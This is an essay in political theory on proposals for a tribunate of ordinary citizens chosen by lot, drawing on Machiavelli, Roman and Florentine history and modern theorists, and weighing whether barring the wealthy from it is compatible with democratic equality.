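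In Machiavelli's account of a similar list, Uguccione de' Ricci revived an old law against the Ghibellines, the former supporters of the emperors, in the mid-fourteenth century to keep his rivals, the Albizzi, out of office. Many people believed that the Albizzi descended from Ghibellines. Piero degli Albizzi realised that opposing the law would make him look like one, so he supported it and thereby gained influence. Machiavelli concluded that no law does a republic more damage than one that reaches far back in time, much as he had said of Rome's agrarian law.

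### Who gained?

Small traders and craftsmen gained less from guild governments than it seemed they would. In Perugia, priors chosen from the guilds took over in 1303. The historian John Grundman argued that this moved power from big businessmen to shopkeepers and artisans, but Dean points out that the lists of priors do not support this. The merchants' guild was entitled to two of the ten places, and large guilds such as the fishmongers and the cobblers very rarely won one of the other eight. By 1342 a prior also needed a house worth at least 200 lire.

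In Florence rich merchants had led the change from the beginning. The chronicler Giovanni Villani says the pressure for the priorate came from the Calimala, which included some of the most powerful men in the city, although Dean quotes the historian John Najemy's description of the priorate as "a revolutionary innovation imposed on the city's patriciate". In 1328 the Florentines adopted a new method of choosing priors. Several committees listed popolani over thirty whom they considered worthy, and 98 officials then voted on each name with black and white beans. Anyone with at least 68 black beans went into the pool from which the city drew its priors by lot. Dean argues that this favoured oligarchy, because it marked out a political class in advance and assured it of future office. The Medici later controlled the government partly by managing whose names were in the pool.

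Bologna's popolo was broader but became hereditary. Ascheri reports that its legal privileges eventually covered almost half the population, and that a council of 4,000 chose men for nearly 2,000 offices in a city that had about 60,000 people at its peak. Blanshei calls this an oligarchy, but Ascheri is wary of the word because Bologna's leading groups kept changing. Far more people had a share in this government than in most modern ones, but the other half of the city and the peasants outside it had few ways to join.

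Florence's wool guild set the working conditions of the wool workers, called Ciompi, and punished them. The workers could not join it or form a guild of their own, and only guild members could hold office. In June 1378 the standard-bearer, Salvestro de' Medici, proposed reviving the laws against the magnates, mainly to weaken his rivals. The unrest that followed soon went further than he wanted. In July workers and small craftsmen seized the government palace and made Michele di Lando, a wool comber, standard-bearer. The new regime created three guilds for some 13,000 men, including one for the Ciompi, and gave them a share of the priorate.

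By the end of August the Ciompi had made further demands, and Michele himself led the guild forces that defeated them. The government dissolved their guild at once, and in 1382 a more conservative regime abolished the other two. The guildsmen had argued that magnates should not have power over people who had no share in government, but they would not accept the same argument from their own workers.

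### Rome and Florence

Machiavelli thought Florence had gone wrong by shutting the nobles out. He wrote that Rome's nobles and people settled their early quarrels by argument and ended them with laws, while Florence's fought and ended theirs with exile and death. He attributed the difference to what the people of each city wanted. Rome's plebeians wanted to share the highest offices with the nobles, who could give way without losing their own position. Florence's people wanted to govern alone, so the nobles fought harder, and the winners then made laws for their own benefit.

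He also believed that sharing office made Rome stronger, because plebeians who commanded armies beside nobles acquired their military skill. Florence's nobles lost that skill as they learned to behave like commoners, and the commoners never gained it. But he also thought that Rome's conflicts took it from equality to "a very great inequality", and that in the end it could not maintain itself without a prince. Florence arrived at "a wonderful equality", and a wise lawgiver could have given it any form of government.

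Machiavelli's comparison of Rome and Florence is too neat. Rome's nobles were unwilling to concede much over land, as Tiberius Gracchus found. Florence's military decline also had other causes, since cities all over Italy were coming to rely on hired soldiers. Machiavelli wrote the book on commission from the Medici and presented it to a Medici pope, so he had reason to be careful in describing the city's old parties. His point about motives is still persuasive, because people who can keep some of their power have less reason to fight than people who stand to lose all of it. McCormick's tribunate would follow Rome here by barring the wealthy from one body while leaving them free to sit in Congress.

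## How would a modern tribunate chosen by lot work?

Roman voters elected their tribunes, but the idea of choosing them by lottery goes back to a plan that Machiavelli wrote for Florence after the Medici returned to power. *McCormick, Machiavellian Democracy* (2012), a scholarly review of McCormick's book, describes the plan's officials, called provosts, who would be chosen by lot from outside the great families. A provost had to be present when the city's two leading councils met. He could suspend a decision and appeal to the Great Council, the large citizen assembly, but could not overturn it himself. Vergara adds that the provosts would take turns living in the government palace, where they could see how officials made decisions and struck deals.

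McCormick first suggested something similar for the United States in *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006) and developed the idea in *Machiavellian Democracy*. His tribunes would have stronger powers than Machiavelli's provosts, but could use each one only once or a few times a year.

### The People's Tribunate

A constitutional amendment would create the tribunate. Each year a lottery would pick 51 citizens from the adult population. McCormick would exclude the wealthiest tenth of family households, according to Equality by Lot (2011), a blog about choosing officials by lottery. He would also exclude people who have made a career of holding public office, according to *Power to the People*, Vermeule's review of McCormick's book. Members would serve for one year and could not serve again. They would meet every working day and receive a year's salary, so a bus driver could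 afford to accept a place.

The tribunes would decide by majority, so 26 votes would carry a motion. Each year the tribunate could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. It could also call one national referendum, and a proposal voters approved would have the force of a federal statute. Finally, it could start impeachment proceedings against one federal official from each branch of government.

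Majority voting avoids the problem Tiberius Gracchus had with Octavius, since nobody could block a law by winning over a single tribune. But McCormick's tribunes would lack the Roman tribune's power to rescue a citizen from arrest. A body of 51 that has to debate and vote could not act in time, and it would soon run out of vetoes if it tried. Americans would still depend on the courts for that protection.

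The tribunate's power to impeach would be limited. The House of Representatives now brings the charges and the Senate tries them, with a two-thirds vote needed to convict. The tribunate could start a case, but Vergara points out that the Senate, which twice acquitted Donald Trump, would still judge it. Thirty-four of the hundred senators could therefore protect an official whom every tribune wanted to remove. Machiavelli's complaint about small courts applies to the Senate too.

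Vergara reports that in 2018 McCormick proposed a much harsher remedy, in which large juries of common citizens would try officials and private citizens for corruption or treason. Wealthy citizens and public officials could face the death penalty, but the poor could not. He argued that rich people escape lesser punishments by obtaining pardons, breaking out of jail or returning early from exile. Machiavelli's point about small courts supports large juries but not the death penalty, which would give accused officials a strong reason to use force to resist trial. Machiavelli saw this danger in Florence, where nobles who stood to lose everything fought harder.

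The referendum is the only one of these powers that could create a new law. The United States has never held a national referendum, so the closest precedents come from elsewhere. McCormick cites one, the Citizens' Assembly of British Columbia, which the Canadian province selected partly by lottery and allowed to put a new voting system on the ballot. Nearly 58 percent of voters supported its plan in 2005, but the government had required 60 percent, and a second vote in 2009 failed by a wide margin. A tribunate's referendum would depend just as heavily on the threshold. Even if it passed, it would produce an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal unless that year's tribunes used their legislative veto to block the repeal.

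### A tax law meets the veto

Arlen and Rossi give an example of a law that a plebeian assembly might want to stop. American taxpayers can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, which saves more for donors in higher tax brackets. Suppose Congress extended the deduction to cover what most people would call political activism, such as paying for campaigns that cast doubt on climate change. Wealthy donors could then pass part of the cost of their activism on to other taxpayers.

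Under McCormick's rules, the tribunes would study the law, call witnesses and hold public hearings. If at least 26 of them voted to veto the law, it would be void, and Congress would have to wait a year before proposing it again. By then all 51 tribunes would have left office. Their successors would have to hear the evidence again and decide whether to use their own legislative veto on the same law. Blocking it for ten years might take vetoes from ten tribunates in a row, and none of them could veto any other act of Congress.

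In practice, then, the veto is mostly a power to delay. It is closer to the power of Britain's House of Lords to hold up most bills for about a year than to the Roman *intercessio*. Delay can still be useful, because hearings would draw attention to a law whose sponsors might have preferred none, and the sponsors would have to gather the votes twice. Congressional elections take place every two years, so a one-year delay starting at a random time would have an even chance of including one.

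The amendment would also need to define when a bill counts as the same bill. Otherwise Congress could change a few figures and pass it again the next week. A test based on the law's main effects would be harder to evade than one based on its wording, but somebody would have to apply it. If the Supreme Court did, the tribunate's strength would depend on one of the institutions it is supposed to check.

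Real laws are also rarely as simple as this one. The law that extended President George W. Bush's tax cuts in December 2010 kept tax rates down for everyone, including the rich, but it also cut the payroll tax that workers pay and continued benefits for the long-term unemployed. Tribunes who wanted to stop only the tax cuts for the rich would have had to reject the whole law. Congress could protect almost any favour to the wealthy by including it in a law that ordinary people need.

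The tribunes could get around this if they were allowed to strike out single provisions, as many state governors can with spending bills. That would make the veto much stronger but also more disruptive, because legislators could no longer count on a compromise surviving intact. A party that made concessions to win the unemployment benefits might see the tribunate strike out the benefits and leave the concessions in place.

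### What does excluding the richest tenth change?

A lottery already makes it hard for a small group to dominate an office, so the main effect of the exclusion is to keep out a few affluent members. Suppose the draw were open to everyone and, for simplicity, that the richest tenth of households contained a tenth of adults. Those adults would win an average of 5.1 of the 51 seats. The chance that they would win none is 0.9^51, or about 0.5 percent, and they would win a majority only about once in five trillion draws.

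The exclusion thus replaces about five affluent members with five others. This could change the result of a close vote. Without it, if all five affluent members voted against a veto, its supporters would need 26 of the other 46 members, or 57 percent, instead of 51 percent. Affluent members might also influence discussion more than their number suggests, since many would be used to running meetings and arguing a case. They might also get more than five seats, because organisers of citizens' assemblies usually let people decline an invitation, and better-off people tend to accept more often. If members of the richest tenth were twice as likely to accept as everyone else, they would fill about nine seats.

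Smaller elites would usually win no seats in an open draw. The richest 1 percent would win about half a seat on average, with a 60 percent chance of winning none. In a country of 270 million adults, a group of 1,000 people, such as the wealthiest investors, would win a seat about once in 5,300 annual draws.

The lottery by itself therefore keeps out the oligarchs who worry Arlen and Rossi most, and the exclusion mainly affects people like the two teachers in Bakersfield. Still, a reasonable argument for the exclusion is that the affluent often share the interests of the very rich on questions such as tax. A billionaire would be far more likely to influence the tribunate from outside, through its expert advisers or the campaigns around it, than by being drawn for a seat.

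The same arithmetic limits another advantage that plebeian theorists see in the lottery. Vergara says it would give common citizens an equal, if very slim, chance to see and exercise power. With 243 million eligible adults, the chance would be about one in 4.8 million each year, or one in 80,000 over sixty years of adult life. Very few people would ever meet a former tribune, so anything citizens learned about politics from the tribunate would have to come mostly from its public hearings.

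### Other ways to build one

Arlen and Rossi worry that a single tribunate could not handle several political problems at once. They would replace it with five assemblies of 51 non-wealthy citizens chosen by lot, each watching one way that money becomes influence. One would examine people in public office and could start one impeachment a year. The others would cover direct lobbying, indirect spending through groups such as Super PACs (which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates), ownership of the mass media, and philanthropy. Each of these four could propose one referendum a year and veto one law, executive order or court decision in its field.

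They would also extend the term to two years so that members could build expertise. McCormick concedes that ordinary citizens have a "more elongated learning curve" than elites, who recognize their own interests sooner. Philanthropy and campaign finance are technical enough to make the second year worthwhile, although lobbyists would also have longer to get to know the members.

Dividing the assemblies by field has a drawback that Arlen and Rossi do not discuss. Their assemblies would monitor how wealth influences government, but much of what the wealthy want from government falls outside those fields. A cut in the estate tax, for example, concerns neither lobbying rules nor the media, so on a strict reading none of the five assemblies could veto it, although McCormick's single tribunate could. It might work better to have specialised assemblies investigate and a general one hold the veto.

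They also suggest that an assembly could call a referendum to overturn *Citizens United*. A referendum with only the force of a statute could not do this, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the Constitution, which overrides statutes. The assembly would need the power to propose constitutional amendments or to veto such a decision itself.

Other theorists would change who takes part. Prinz and Westphal (2024), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, would draw members from all the inhabitants of a country. They argue that excluding people by income, wealth or education assumes that ordinary people and elites are divided only by traditional class conflict. Power can also be cultural or social, and nobody yet knows all the forms it takes. Members drawn this broadly might notice conflicts that the tribunate's designers had not thought of. Prinz and Westphal therefore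 want the tribunate not only to oppose concentrated power but also to bring new disputes into the open, force neglected subjects onto the political agenda and try out policies. They have also proposed applying the idea to climate policy through a Climate Tribunate.

Their open draw gives up little protection against a very small elite, as the arithmetic shows. It gives up more against the affluent as a class, who would regain their five or more seats. It would also be easier to run, because no official would have to inspect people's finances before they could serve.

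Lawrence Hamilton's *Freedom Is Power* (2014) proposes instead that the least powerful groups elect a quarter of the legislature. Those members could help write laws every day, whereas McCormick's tribunes could intervene only a few times a year. But a quarter of the votes cannot pass or defeat a bill alone, and elections would bring back the bias that Manin described. In a 2016 article, Dirk Jörke suggested class-specific votes, which would let poorer citizens decide without the rest of the electorate.

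| Design | Who takes part, and for how long | Who is barred | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick | 51 people drawn by lot, for one year | The richest tenth of households and career office-holders | Three vetoes, one referendum and three impeachments a year |
| Arlen and Rossi | Five assemblies of 51 drawn by lot, for two years | The wealthy | Four vetoes, four referendums and one impeachment a year, each within one assembly's field |
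| Prinz and Westphal | An assembly drawn by lot from all inhabitants | Nobody | Contesting concentrated power, setting the agenda and trying out policies |
| Hamilton | A quarter of legislators, elected by the least powerful groups | Other groups, from electing those members | Making laws alongside other legislators |
| Jörke | Poorer citizens, in votes of their own | Other classes, from those votes | A special veto |

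Gordon Arlen has separately proposed citizen tax juries, which would question rich individuals and companies about how they avoid tax. Much tax avoidance is legal, so a criminal court cannot punish it, but a jury could make people explain it in public and could recommend changes to the law. These juries are more modest than a tribunate, and a government could try one without amending its constitution.

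### Decoys

Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, found McCormick's proposals as plausible as such proposals can be, but he noted that elites would plan around the rules. If the tribunate can veto only one law a year, people who want a bad law can arrange for Congress to pass two, so that one survives.

Both the decoy and the law its sponsors really want need majorities in the House and Senate. The tribunes would presumably veto whichever they thought worse, so the decoy has to look worse, which makes it harder to pass. But the sponsors may not need to plan a decoy. Congress usually passes a few hundred laws in each two-year term, and even if most are minor, several could favour the wealthy in the same year.

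Once the tribunes had used their veto, Congress could pass any law without risking another veto until the next tribunate took office. The tribunes would therefore do better to wait until the end of their term, then compare all the year's laws and strike down the worst. Until then, legislators might soften their bills to avoid the veto. Waiting would work only if the tribunes could veto a law that had been in force for months, and people might by then have made plans that relied on it.

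One response to Vermeule's objection is to give the tribunate more vetoes, as Arlen and Rossi's scheme partly does. If the tribunate had three legislative vetoes, elites would have to propose four bad laws to get one through. But each extra veto strengthens another objection.

### Another way to say no

A bill in the United States must already pass the House and the Senate, where a minority can often hold it up, and then survive the president and the courts. The tribunate would add another obstacle. Only about a third of the policy changes in Gilens's data took place, so making change even harder may seem a strange way to help ordinary people. If existing law already favours the wealthy, a body that can only block changes will preserve their advantage.

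One veto a year would not slow Congress much, though, and the tribunes would have little reason to use it against a law that helped people like themselves. More seriously, the veto alone would not let them replace what they blocked. Austrup argues that plebeian bodies need the power to make laws as well as to stop them. McCormick would give the tribunate some of that power through an annual referendum, which it could use to put a higher minimum wage to the voters even if Congress refused to debate one.

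Arlen and Rossi are wary of referendums, however, because of the evidence that people vote by group. They point out that views about the European Union only partly decided Britain's Brexit vote in 2016. They think a referendum would work better if it openly addressed voters as members of an economic class. That is a guess, and even if the tribunate chose the question, a well-funded campaign could lead voters to see it as one about race, religion or party.

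To limit delay, *Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* proposes "neo-tribunes" who could not veto a law, only call a referendum to repeal it. New laws could then take effect without waiting for the tribunes. This would reduce gridlock, but a harmful law could operate until the vote, and some harms, such as the sale of public land, are hard to undo.

### Whom would 51 people represent?

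The tribunate's veto would bind everyone, but a random sample that leaves out the wealthiest tenth can't claim to resemble the whole population. McCormick's defenders can answer that the tribunate is not supposed to represent the whole country. Congress already claims to do that, and the wealthy could still vote for it, donate to campaigns and run for seats, as well as vote in any referendum. This answers the complaint that the tribunate would leave them without representation, but it doesn't settle whether excluding them is fair.

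Even if nobody were excluded, a random sample of 51 people could differ a lot from the citizens it was drawn from. If 45 percent of eligible citizens favoured a veto, and members voted as those citizens would, chance alone would produce a majority for it in about 24 percent of draws. In a body of 501, the figure would be about 1 percent. Deliberation, one of the reasons for having such a body, might change members' minds, but it would not remove the effect of an unusual draw. A larger tribunate would cost more and give each member less time to speak, but the extra cost seems worth paying for a body that could overturn decisions of all three branches of government. Requiring 60 percent for a veto would also help, although it would make the tribunate easier to resist.

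The 2012 reviewer doubted that the other nine tenths have enough in common to act together. Rome and Florence had legal rules about who could vote or hold office, so it was clear who "the people" were. McCormick's tribunes could include evangelical conservatives, Tea Party supporters and progressives, and the reviewer expected them to repeat the arguments that already divide the country.

Arlen and Rossi hope that a body without wealthy members would make people more aware of the economic interests they share. They point to ancient Athens, where ordinary jurors drew on a common identity when judging members of the elite. But American voters already have strong party identities, and the theory of voting that Arlen and Rossi adopt gives little reason to think those identities would weaken among tribunes. If the tribunes voted by party in an evenly divided country, each party would win control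 in about half of the draws. The majority would then veto the other party's most important law, whether or not that law favoured the rich.

The lottery offers some protection against this. Tribunes would not need a party's nomination or money, and they could not run for another term, so a party leader would have little to offer them or threaten them with. They might also come to trust one another over a year of daily meetings. McCormick's design depends on that trust, because parties would compete for control of a divided tribunate as they do for other political institutions.

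### Who could dismiss a tribune?

Voters could do nothing about a tribune's decisions they disliked, because they would not have chosen the tribune and could not vote against one who was leaving anyway. The neo-tribunes proposal treats this as the main practical weakness of McCormick's scheme.

Tribunes, like jurors, would not answer to voters. That independence is part of why people trust juries, but a jury decides one case under rules that a judge explains, while a tribunate would choose its own targets and could affect the whole country. As a check, McCormick would let the next year's tribunes indict their predecessors, individually or as a group, by a two-thirds vote (34 of the 51). This might deter tribunes from taking bribes. It is less suited to bad judgement, because tribunes who feared prosecution for an unpopular veto might avoid using the veto at all.

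The neo-tribunes would answer to the public more directly. If they called three referendums and lost them all, they would all lose office and a lottery would choose their replacements. This would give them a reason to pick laws that most people wanted to repeal. But the rule does not fit easily with the rest of McCormick's design, because his tribunes could call only one referendum in their single year and so could never lose three. For the rule to work, they would need longer terms or more referendums.

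It would also matter how the rules defined a failed referendum. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes, and opponents of repeal have often told their supporters to stay at home. Under such a rule, a wealthy minority could help remove the tribunes by keeping turnout low instead of persuading voters. Counting only the votes cast would prevent this, but a small and unusually motivated part of the electorate could then repeal a law that most people had never thought about.

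## Does excluding the wealthy violate democratic equality?

Under McCormick's plan, a surgeon in the richest tenth of households could vote for Congress, run for it and donate to campaigns, but she could never be chosen in the lottery for the tribunate. Some theorists who dislike oligarchy as much as McCormick does think this exclusion is enough to reject the plan.

Formal political equality means that every citizen has the same political rights. Substantive political equality means that citizens have roughly the same real influence. The objection to a wealth bar concerns formal equality. Harting (2023), in *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, sets it out, before rejecting it, roughly as follows:

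1. Democracy requires all citizens to have the same political rights, in all circumstances.
2. A body closed to the wealthy denies some citizens a political right because of the group they belong to.
3. Democracies therefore may not create such a body, however much good it would do.

Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, is the best-known defender of this view. In passages that Harting quotes, she grounds political liberty in the individual ("one head/one vote") and says that democracy must be "radically based on individual equality". She opposes treating "the people" as a class. The history of the vote helps to explain her position, since early representative governments commonly barred the poor from voting and reformers fought those rules by arguing that property had nothing to do with a person's standing as a citizen. If they were right, property arguably shouldn't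 count against the rich either.

Vergara also rejects a wealth bar, although she wants new plebeian institutions and believes that oligarchs dominate modern republics. In her doctoral dissertation, *Assembling the Plebeian Republic* (2019), written under her full surname, Vergara Gonzalez, she accepts barring people who have held high office because a temporary role makes them ineligible. But she argues that excluding people for their wealth would breach the equal liberty all citizens of a liberal republic should have. She considers how a wealth bar would fare under strict scrutiny, a test American courts apply to laws that sort people by race or burden a fundamental right. Under this test, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to it.

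McCormick would create his tribunate by constitutional amendment, so courts would probably never apply the test, but it is also useful for thinking about the moral question. A defender of the exclusion would have to show that the tribunate could not do its job if it had rich members. The best argument Vergara Gonzalez finds is that ordinary people may struggle to challenge ideas that favour an elite when members of that elite are present.

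Vergara distinguishes people who rule from people who do not. Bagg (2021), in *Do we need an anti-oligarchic constitution?*, a review of her later book, points out that a billionaire without an official post would then count as a plebeian. A part-time town councillor of modest means would presumably count as one of the elite. Vergara avoids discriminating by wealth, but lets oligarchs into the institutions meant to restrain them.

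### Exclusions that democracies already accept

Democracies do not open every public role to everyone. A US federal judge who owns a single share in a company must step aside when that company comes before the court. The rule doesn't insult the judge, because it concerns one case and one interest, and she can sell the share. Rich people have a similar interest when a tribunate considers a tax cut for top incomes, but McCormick would also exclude them from decisions on abortion or war, where they have no such interest. A rule modelled on the one for judges would include everyone in the lottery and require members to step aside when they had far more at stake than most citizens. It would be fairer than a blanket ban but harder to run, because someone would have to rule on each case.

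Juries resemble a tribunate more closely, since courts choose jurors by lot. England and Wales kept judges, lawyers and police officers off juries until 2004, partly for fear that other jurors would defer to them. Vergara Gonzalez raises the same worry about rich people in a small assembly. But Parliament decided that the risk on juries was not serious and dropped the ban. The precedent therefore supports excluding people for their likely influence on a discussion only if the risk is serious.

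Age limits are a less helpful comparison. Nobody under 35 can become president of the United States, but everyone who lives long enough passes that age, so the rule treats people alike over a lifetime. Excluding the wealthy does not, because some families stay in the richest tenth for generations and others never enter it.

India's reserved seats come closest to a class-specific institution. In 131 of the 543 constituencies for the lower house, only members of the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, groups with a long history of exclusion, may stand, though every adult citizen there may vote. Birth bars an upper-caste Indian from standing in nearly a quarter of the seats, yet few people conclude that India has abandoned democratic equality. Hamilton's plan would let the least powerful groups elect a quarter of a legislature, a similar share, but it goes further because other citizens could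 not vote for those members.

Given these cases, a strong presumption in favour of identical eligibility is easier to defend than an absolute requirement. A democracy that closes an office to some citizens should have a reason connected with the work of that office, and should leave their other rights intact. A wealth bar could meet those conditions, and it has one advantage over a rule based on caste. A rich person can leave the excluded group by giving money away, although doing so would gain them only a one in five million chance of a seat each year.

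### The right to strike

Harting defends excluding the wealthy on the grounds that power is already unequal. He distinguishes ideal theory, which describes a just society, from nonideal theory, which is about how to act in an unjust one. He agrees that everyone would be eligible for every office in a just society. But in existing societies, the rich have far more influence than other citizens despite having the same formal rights, and insisting on identical rights can protect that imbalance. Harting quotes McCormick, who calls this insistence the "temptation to fetishize formal equality".

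Harting realises that good results alone will not persuade people who put equal rights before results, so he borrows an argument about strikes from the political theorist Alex Gourevitch. An employer can easily replace low-paid workers who simply stop working. To have a reasonable chance of winning, they may have to occupy the workplace, which breaks the law and infringes the employer's property rights. Liberal democracies promise to protect both property and the right to strike. Gourevitch argues that when the two conflict, the right to strike should come first, because the workers are resisting an oppression that property law helped create.

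Harting sees the same dilemma in politics, where a state can either keep every office open to everyone and leave the rich in control, or close one office to the rich and give other citizens a way to resist. He argues that if workers may infringe property rights to resist oppression, citizens may limit formal equality for the same purpose.

The comparison favours Harting in one respect, because an occupation can cost an employer a fortune, while a wealth bar deprives each rich citizen of only a tiny chance of a seat. Urbinati could reply that the real harm is the lower status the state has given some citizens.

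The comparison is weaker in other respects. Employers have power over workers partly because they own the workplace, so in Gourevitch's case the right that the strike overrides is part of the cause of the oppression. Eligibility for a lottery is not what gives the rich their influence. They gain it by spending money on campaigns, lobbying and the media, so a limit on political spending would be a closer parallel to the strike. Such a limit would also override a right in the United States, where the Supreme Court treats much of this spending as protected speech, but it would be a right that the rich use to gain power.

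A strike also usually ends within weeks, while a constitutional bar could last for generations. Gourevitch's argument is itself controversial. Someone who thinks strikers should never occupy a factory will not be persuaded by it to accept a wealth bar.

The biggest gap in the case for exclusion is that it doesn't show exclusion is necessary. Gourevitch defends workplace occupations because workers often cannot win without them, but an open lottery would already give people outside the richest tenth about 46 of a tribunate's 51 seats. Harting compares a class-specific body with the usual institutions of representative government, so his argument supports creating a tribunate more than it supports keeping the rich out of it.

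### Burdens for the richest

Jeffrey Green defends special treatment of the rich on other grounds in *The Shadow of Unfairness* (2016). Vergara Gonzalez explains that Green thinks wealth will always spill over into politics, even in the most enlightened liberal democracy. He wants a plebeian politics that aims at "the identification and regulation of the most advantaged class".

Liberals already single out the poorest for special concern, as the philosopher John Rawls did when he judged economic inequalities by how they affect the least advantaged. Green argues that liberals should single out the richest as well, partly to protect politics from them and partly as redress. He thinks that if a society cannot give everyone a fair chance of influence, the people who gain most from that failure owe the others something. He would accept some measures that make the richest poorer without making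 anyone else richer, and he defends the "reasonable envy" behind them.

Excluding the wealthy makes more sense when money buys influence, because one person's influence depends on how much others have. Halving a billionaire's political budget would increase everyone else's share of influence even if nobody received the money. If money bought only luxuries, excluding the wealthy would look like spite.

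Classical Athens imposed such burdens on its richest citizens, who had to pay for warships and dramatic choruses but could still vote in the assembly. Green's argument likewise supports taxes and duties more directly than exclusion from office. It also concerns the superrich, whereas McCormick's proposal would mostly exclude people who are merely well off.

Vergara Gonzalez complains that Green asks too little of ordinary citizens. He advises them to find solace from their second-class status in a partial withdrawal from politics, modelled on the philosophy of Epicurus. She replies that Rome's plebeians won their offices by fighting for power.

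### Institutions meant to end

Plebeian republicans generally follow Machiavelli in treating the conflict between the few and the many as permanent, so they would make their institutions permanent too. Harting thinks this creates a second problem. If a constitution always divides citizens into the wealthy and the rest, people may come to believe that every society must have a wealthy class. Making the division permanent also means giving up hope that everyone will one day have the same political rights. He compares class-specific bodies with affirmative action, which should aim to overcome the disadvantages that make it necessary.

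Roman history only partly supports this worry. Reserving the tribunate for plebeians did not stop the leading plebeian and patrician families from merging, but the legal label "plebeian" outlasted the division that had given it a purpose.

Plebeian republicans can reply that elites never disappear. Bagg accepts this much of Vergara's theory and writes that in any reasonably complex society "some people will always have significantly more power than others". Others cite the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". Bagg adds that the fiction of universal equality helps elites conceal their advantages, so it is better to admit that elites exist and keep opposing them.

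Harting answers that even if every large society so far has had a wealthy elite, this shows only that a society without one would be hard to build, not that it is impossible. He also points out a difficulty in the plebeian republicans' own plans, which often include a universal basic income, a ceiling on wealth and guaranteed employment. In a country with all three, few people could buy political power, and it is unclear why citizens would still need a body closed to the wealthy.

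Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different things. Bagg is probably right that some people will always have more power, but that power need not come from wealth. In a country with a strict limit on fortunes, the elite might be party officials or generals, and a wealth bar would exclude the wrong people. A popular check may therefore always be needed, even if no single rule about whom to exclude should be permanent.

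Harting would make the institution transitional. The constitution would state that the institution's purpose was to end political privilege based on wealth. He thinks this task could justify greater powers than McCormick's tribunes would have, such as a special veto over tax policy. The institution's members might also be able to call referendums, by a supermajority vote, on taking over strategically important private property. About every ten years, the members or an independent body of citizens would assess whether the institution was working. Voters would then decide whether to keep, change or abolish it.

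It would be hard to tell when the transition was over. Scholars have argued about Gilens's data for more than a decade without settling how much influence the rich have in the United States. A convention trying to measure the effect of ten vetoed laws would have much less evidence. It would do better to use measures fixed in advance, such as the share of political donations that comes from the top 1 percent of donors.

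The referendum creates another difficulty, because the rich could pay for a campaign to abolish the tribunate. If their money decided the result, their success would show that the country still needed a tribunate. Requiring two votes several years apart or limiting campaign spending would make it harder for them to buy the result.

The tribunate's supporters might be no better as judges. Harting thinks the tribunate should be abolished if it succeeds or clearly fails, so its defenders would have an incentive to report partial success. India's 1950 constitution set the reserved seats to lapse after ten years, but Parliament has extended the deadline seven times, most recently to 2030. The extensions may be justified, since caste discrimination continues, but they also suggest that elected politicians are reluctant to end a benefit for a large group of voters. But in 2020 Parliament let a smaller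 provision lapse, under which the president could nominate two members from the tiny Anglo-Indian community.

Early Marxists were more confident about transitions. In 1919 the Austrian theorist Max Adler proposed a working-class senate alongside parliament and expected it to wither away after socialists won office and democratised the economy. Harting thinks he was too optimistic. The Soviet constitution of 1918 went much further, taking the vote from people who hired workers for profit or lived on investments. As a class, they did not regain it until 1936, when elections no longer offered a choice.

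### Would the excluded be dominated?

People who lost the vote in Soviet Russia often also lost ration cards and housing, and their children could lose university places. They had no share in controlling a state that could do almost anything to them, so they were dominated in Pettit's sense. To avoid dominating the rich in this way, a modern tribunate would have to leave them in a very different position.

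Theorists who value non-domination disagree about which institutions achieve it. *Non-domination and Political Institutions* compares the models of Pettit, McCormick and the British theorist Richard Bellamy. Bellamy trusts equal votes and decisions by elected majorities, so by his standard any powerful office closed to some citizens is suspect.

The rich would keep their votes under McCormick's plan, but those votes would protect them less than it seems, because a tenth of the electorate cannot outvote the other nine tenths. Limits on the tribunate's powers would protect them more. For example, if the tribunes vetoed a tax cut, the rich would lose only a benefit that Congress had just given them.

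Vergara Gonzalez describes two further limits. Starting an impeachment would take three quarters of the tribunes, or 39 of the 51. Congress could overturn a referendum if supermajorities in both houses declared its result unconstitutional. She objects to giving Congress this power, because legislators who served the rich could use it to disarm the tribunate. She is right about the danger, but without some appeal the excluded would have to rely on the tribunes' restraint. A court would be a better place for the appeal, since the tribunate is supposed to check Congress.

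Some of McCormick's other ideas are more worrying. The annual veto over a Supreme Court decision could cancel a ruling that protected one person's property or liberty. Harting reports that McCormick would also let the tribunes exclude more people than the richest tenth, if two thirds of the tribunes agreed and voters approved in a national referendum. A bare majority of voters could then exclude a very large minority, so the constitution should cap the share of citizens that the tribunate may exclude.

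McCormick's later proposal for political trials, which would exempt the poor from the death penalty, is incompatible with equal citizenship because it would make a person's punishment depend on their wealth. Vergara Gonzalez adds that it would encourage rich conspirators to recruit poorer ones, who would risk less if caught. Harting's referendums on private property would also need stronger safeguards than a veto on new laws would. He leaves open whether owners would receive compensation. With neither compensation nor a court to hear their case, owners would depend on the goodwill of a majority.

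A narrower wealth bar would not allow the tribunate to dominate the rich if they could vote, run for Congress and go to court, and if the tribunate could do little more than delay new laws. The rich could still complain of unequal treatment, and they would deserve a good reason for being treated differently.

### Leaving the draw open

An open lottery like Prinz and Westphal's avoids the objection altogether. Everyone has the same chance of a seat, and nobody has to decide when the transition is over. The lottery would admit a handful of affluent members. If they might dominate the discussion, organisers could limit speaking time, use small groups with trained moderators and hold secret votes. On the strict standard that Vergara Gonzalez considers, these milder remedies count heavily against excluding the wealthy.

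Open draws would also avoid arguments over weighting the lottery. McCormick suggests giving African American and Native American citizens a greater chance of selection because of the history of racial discrimination in the United States. Vergara Gonzalez sympathises but wonders who would decide which groups had suffered enough to qualify, since women, Hispanics, Muslims and others could also make a claim. If group membership affects the chance of selection, people have a reason to contest any list of favoured groups.

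Excluding the wealthy might still help if, as Arlen and Rossi hope, a body without wealthy members developed a sense of shared interests. Bagg doubts that plebeian institutions can create solidarity by themselves, since many people think of themselves as middle class. Experienced organisers report that solidarity comes from years of work in unions and community groups, and from struggles for concrete goals. Bagg adds that if people did see themselves as plebeians, a plebeian party could win ordinary elections and special institutions would be unnecessary. That goes a little far, since lobbyists and donors would still approach the party's leaders once in office.

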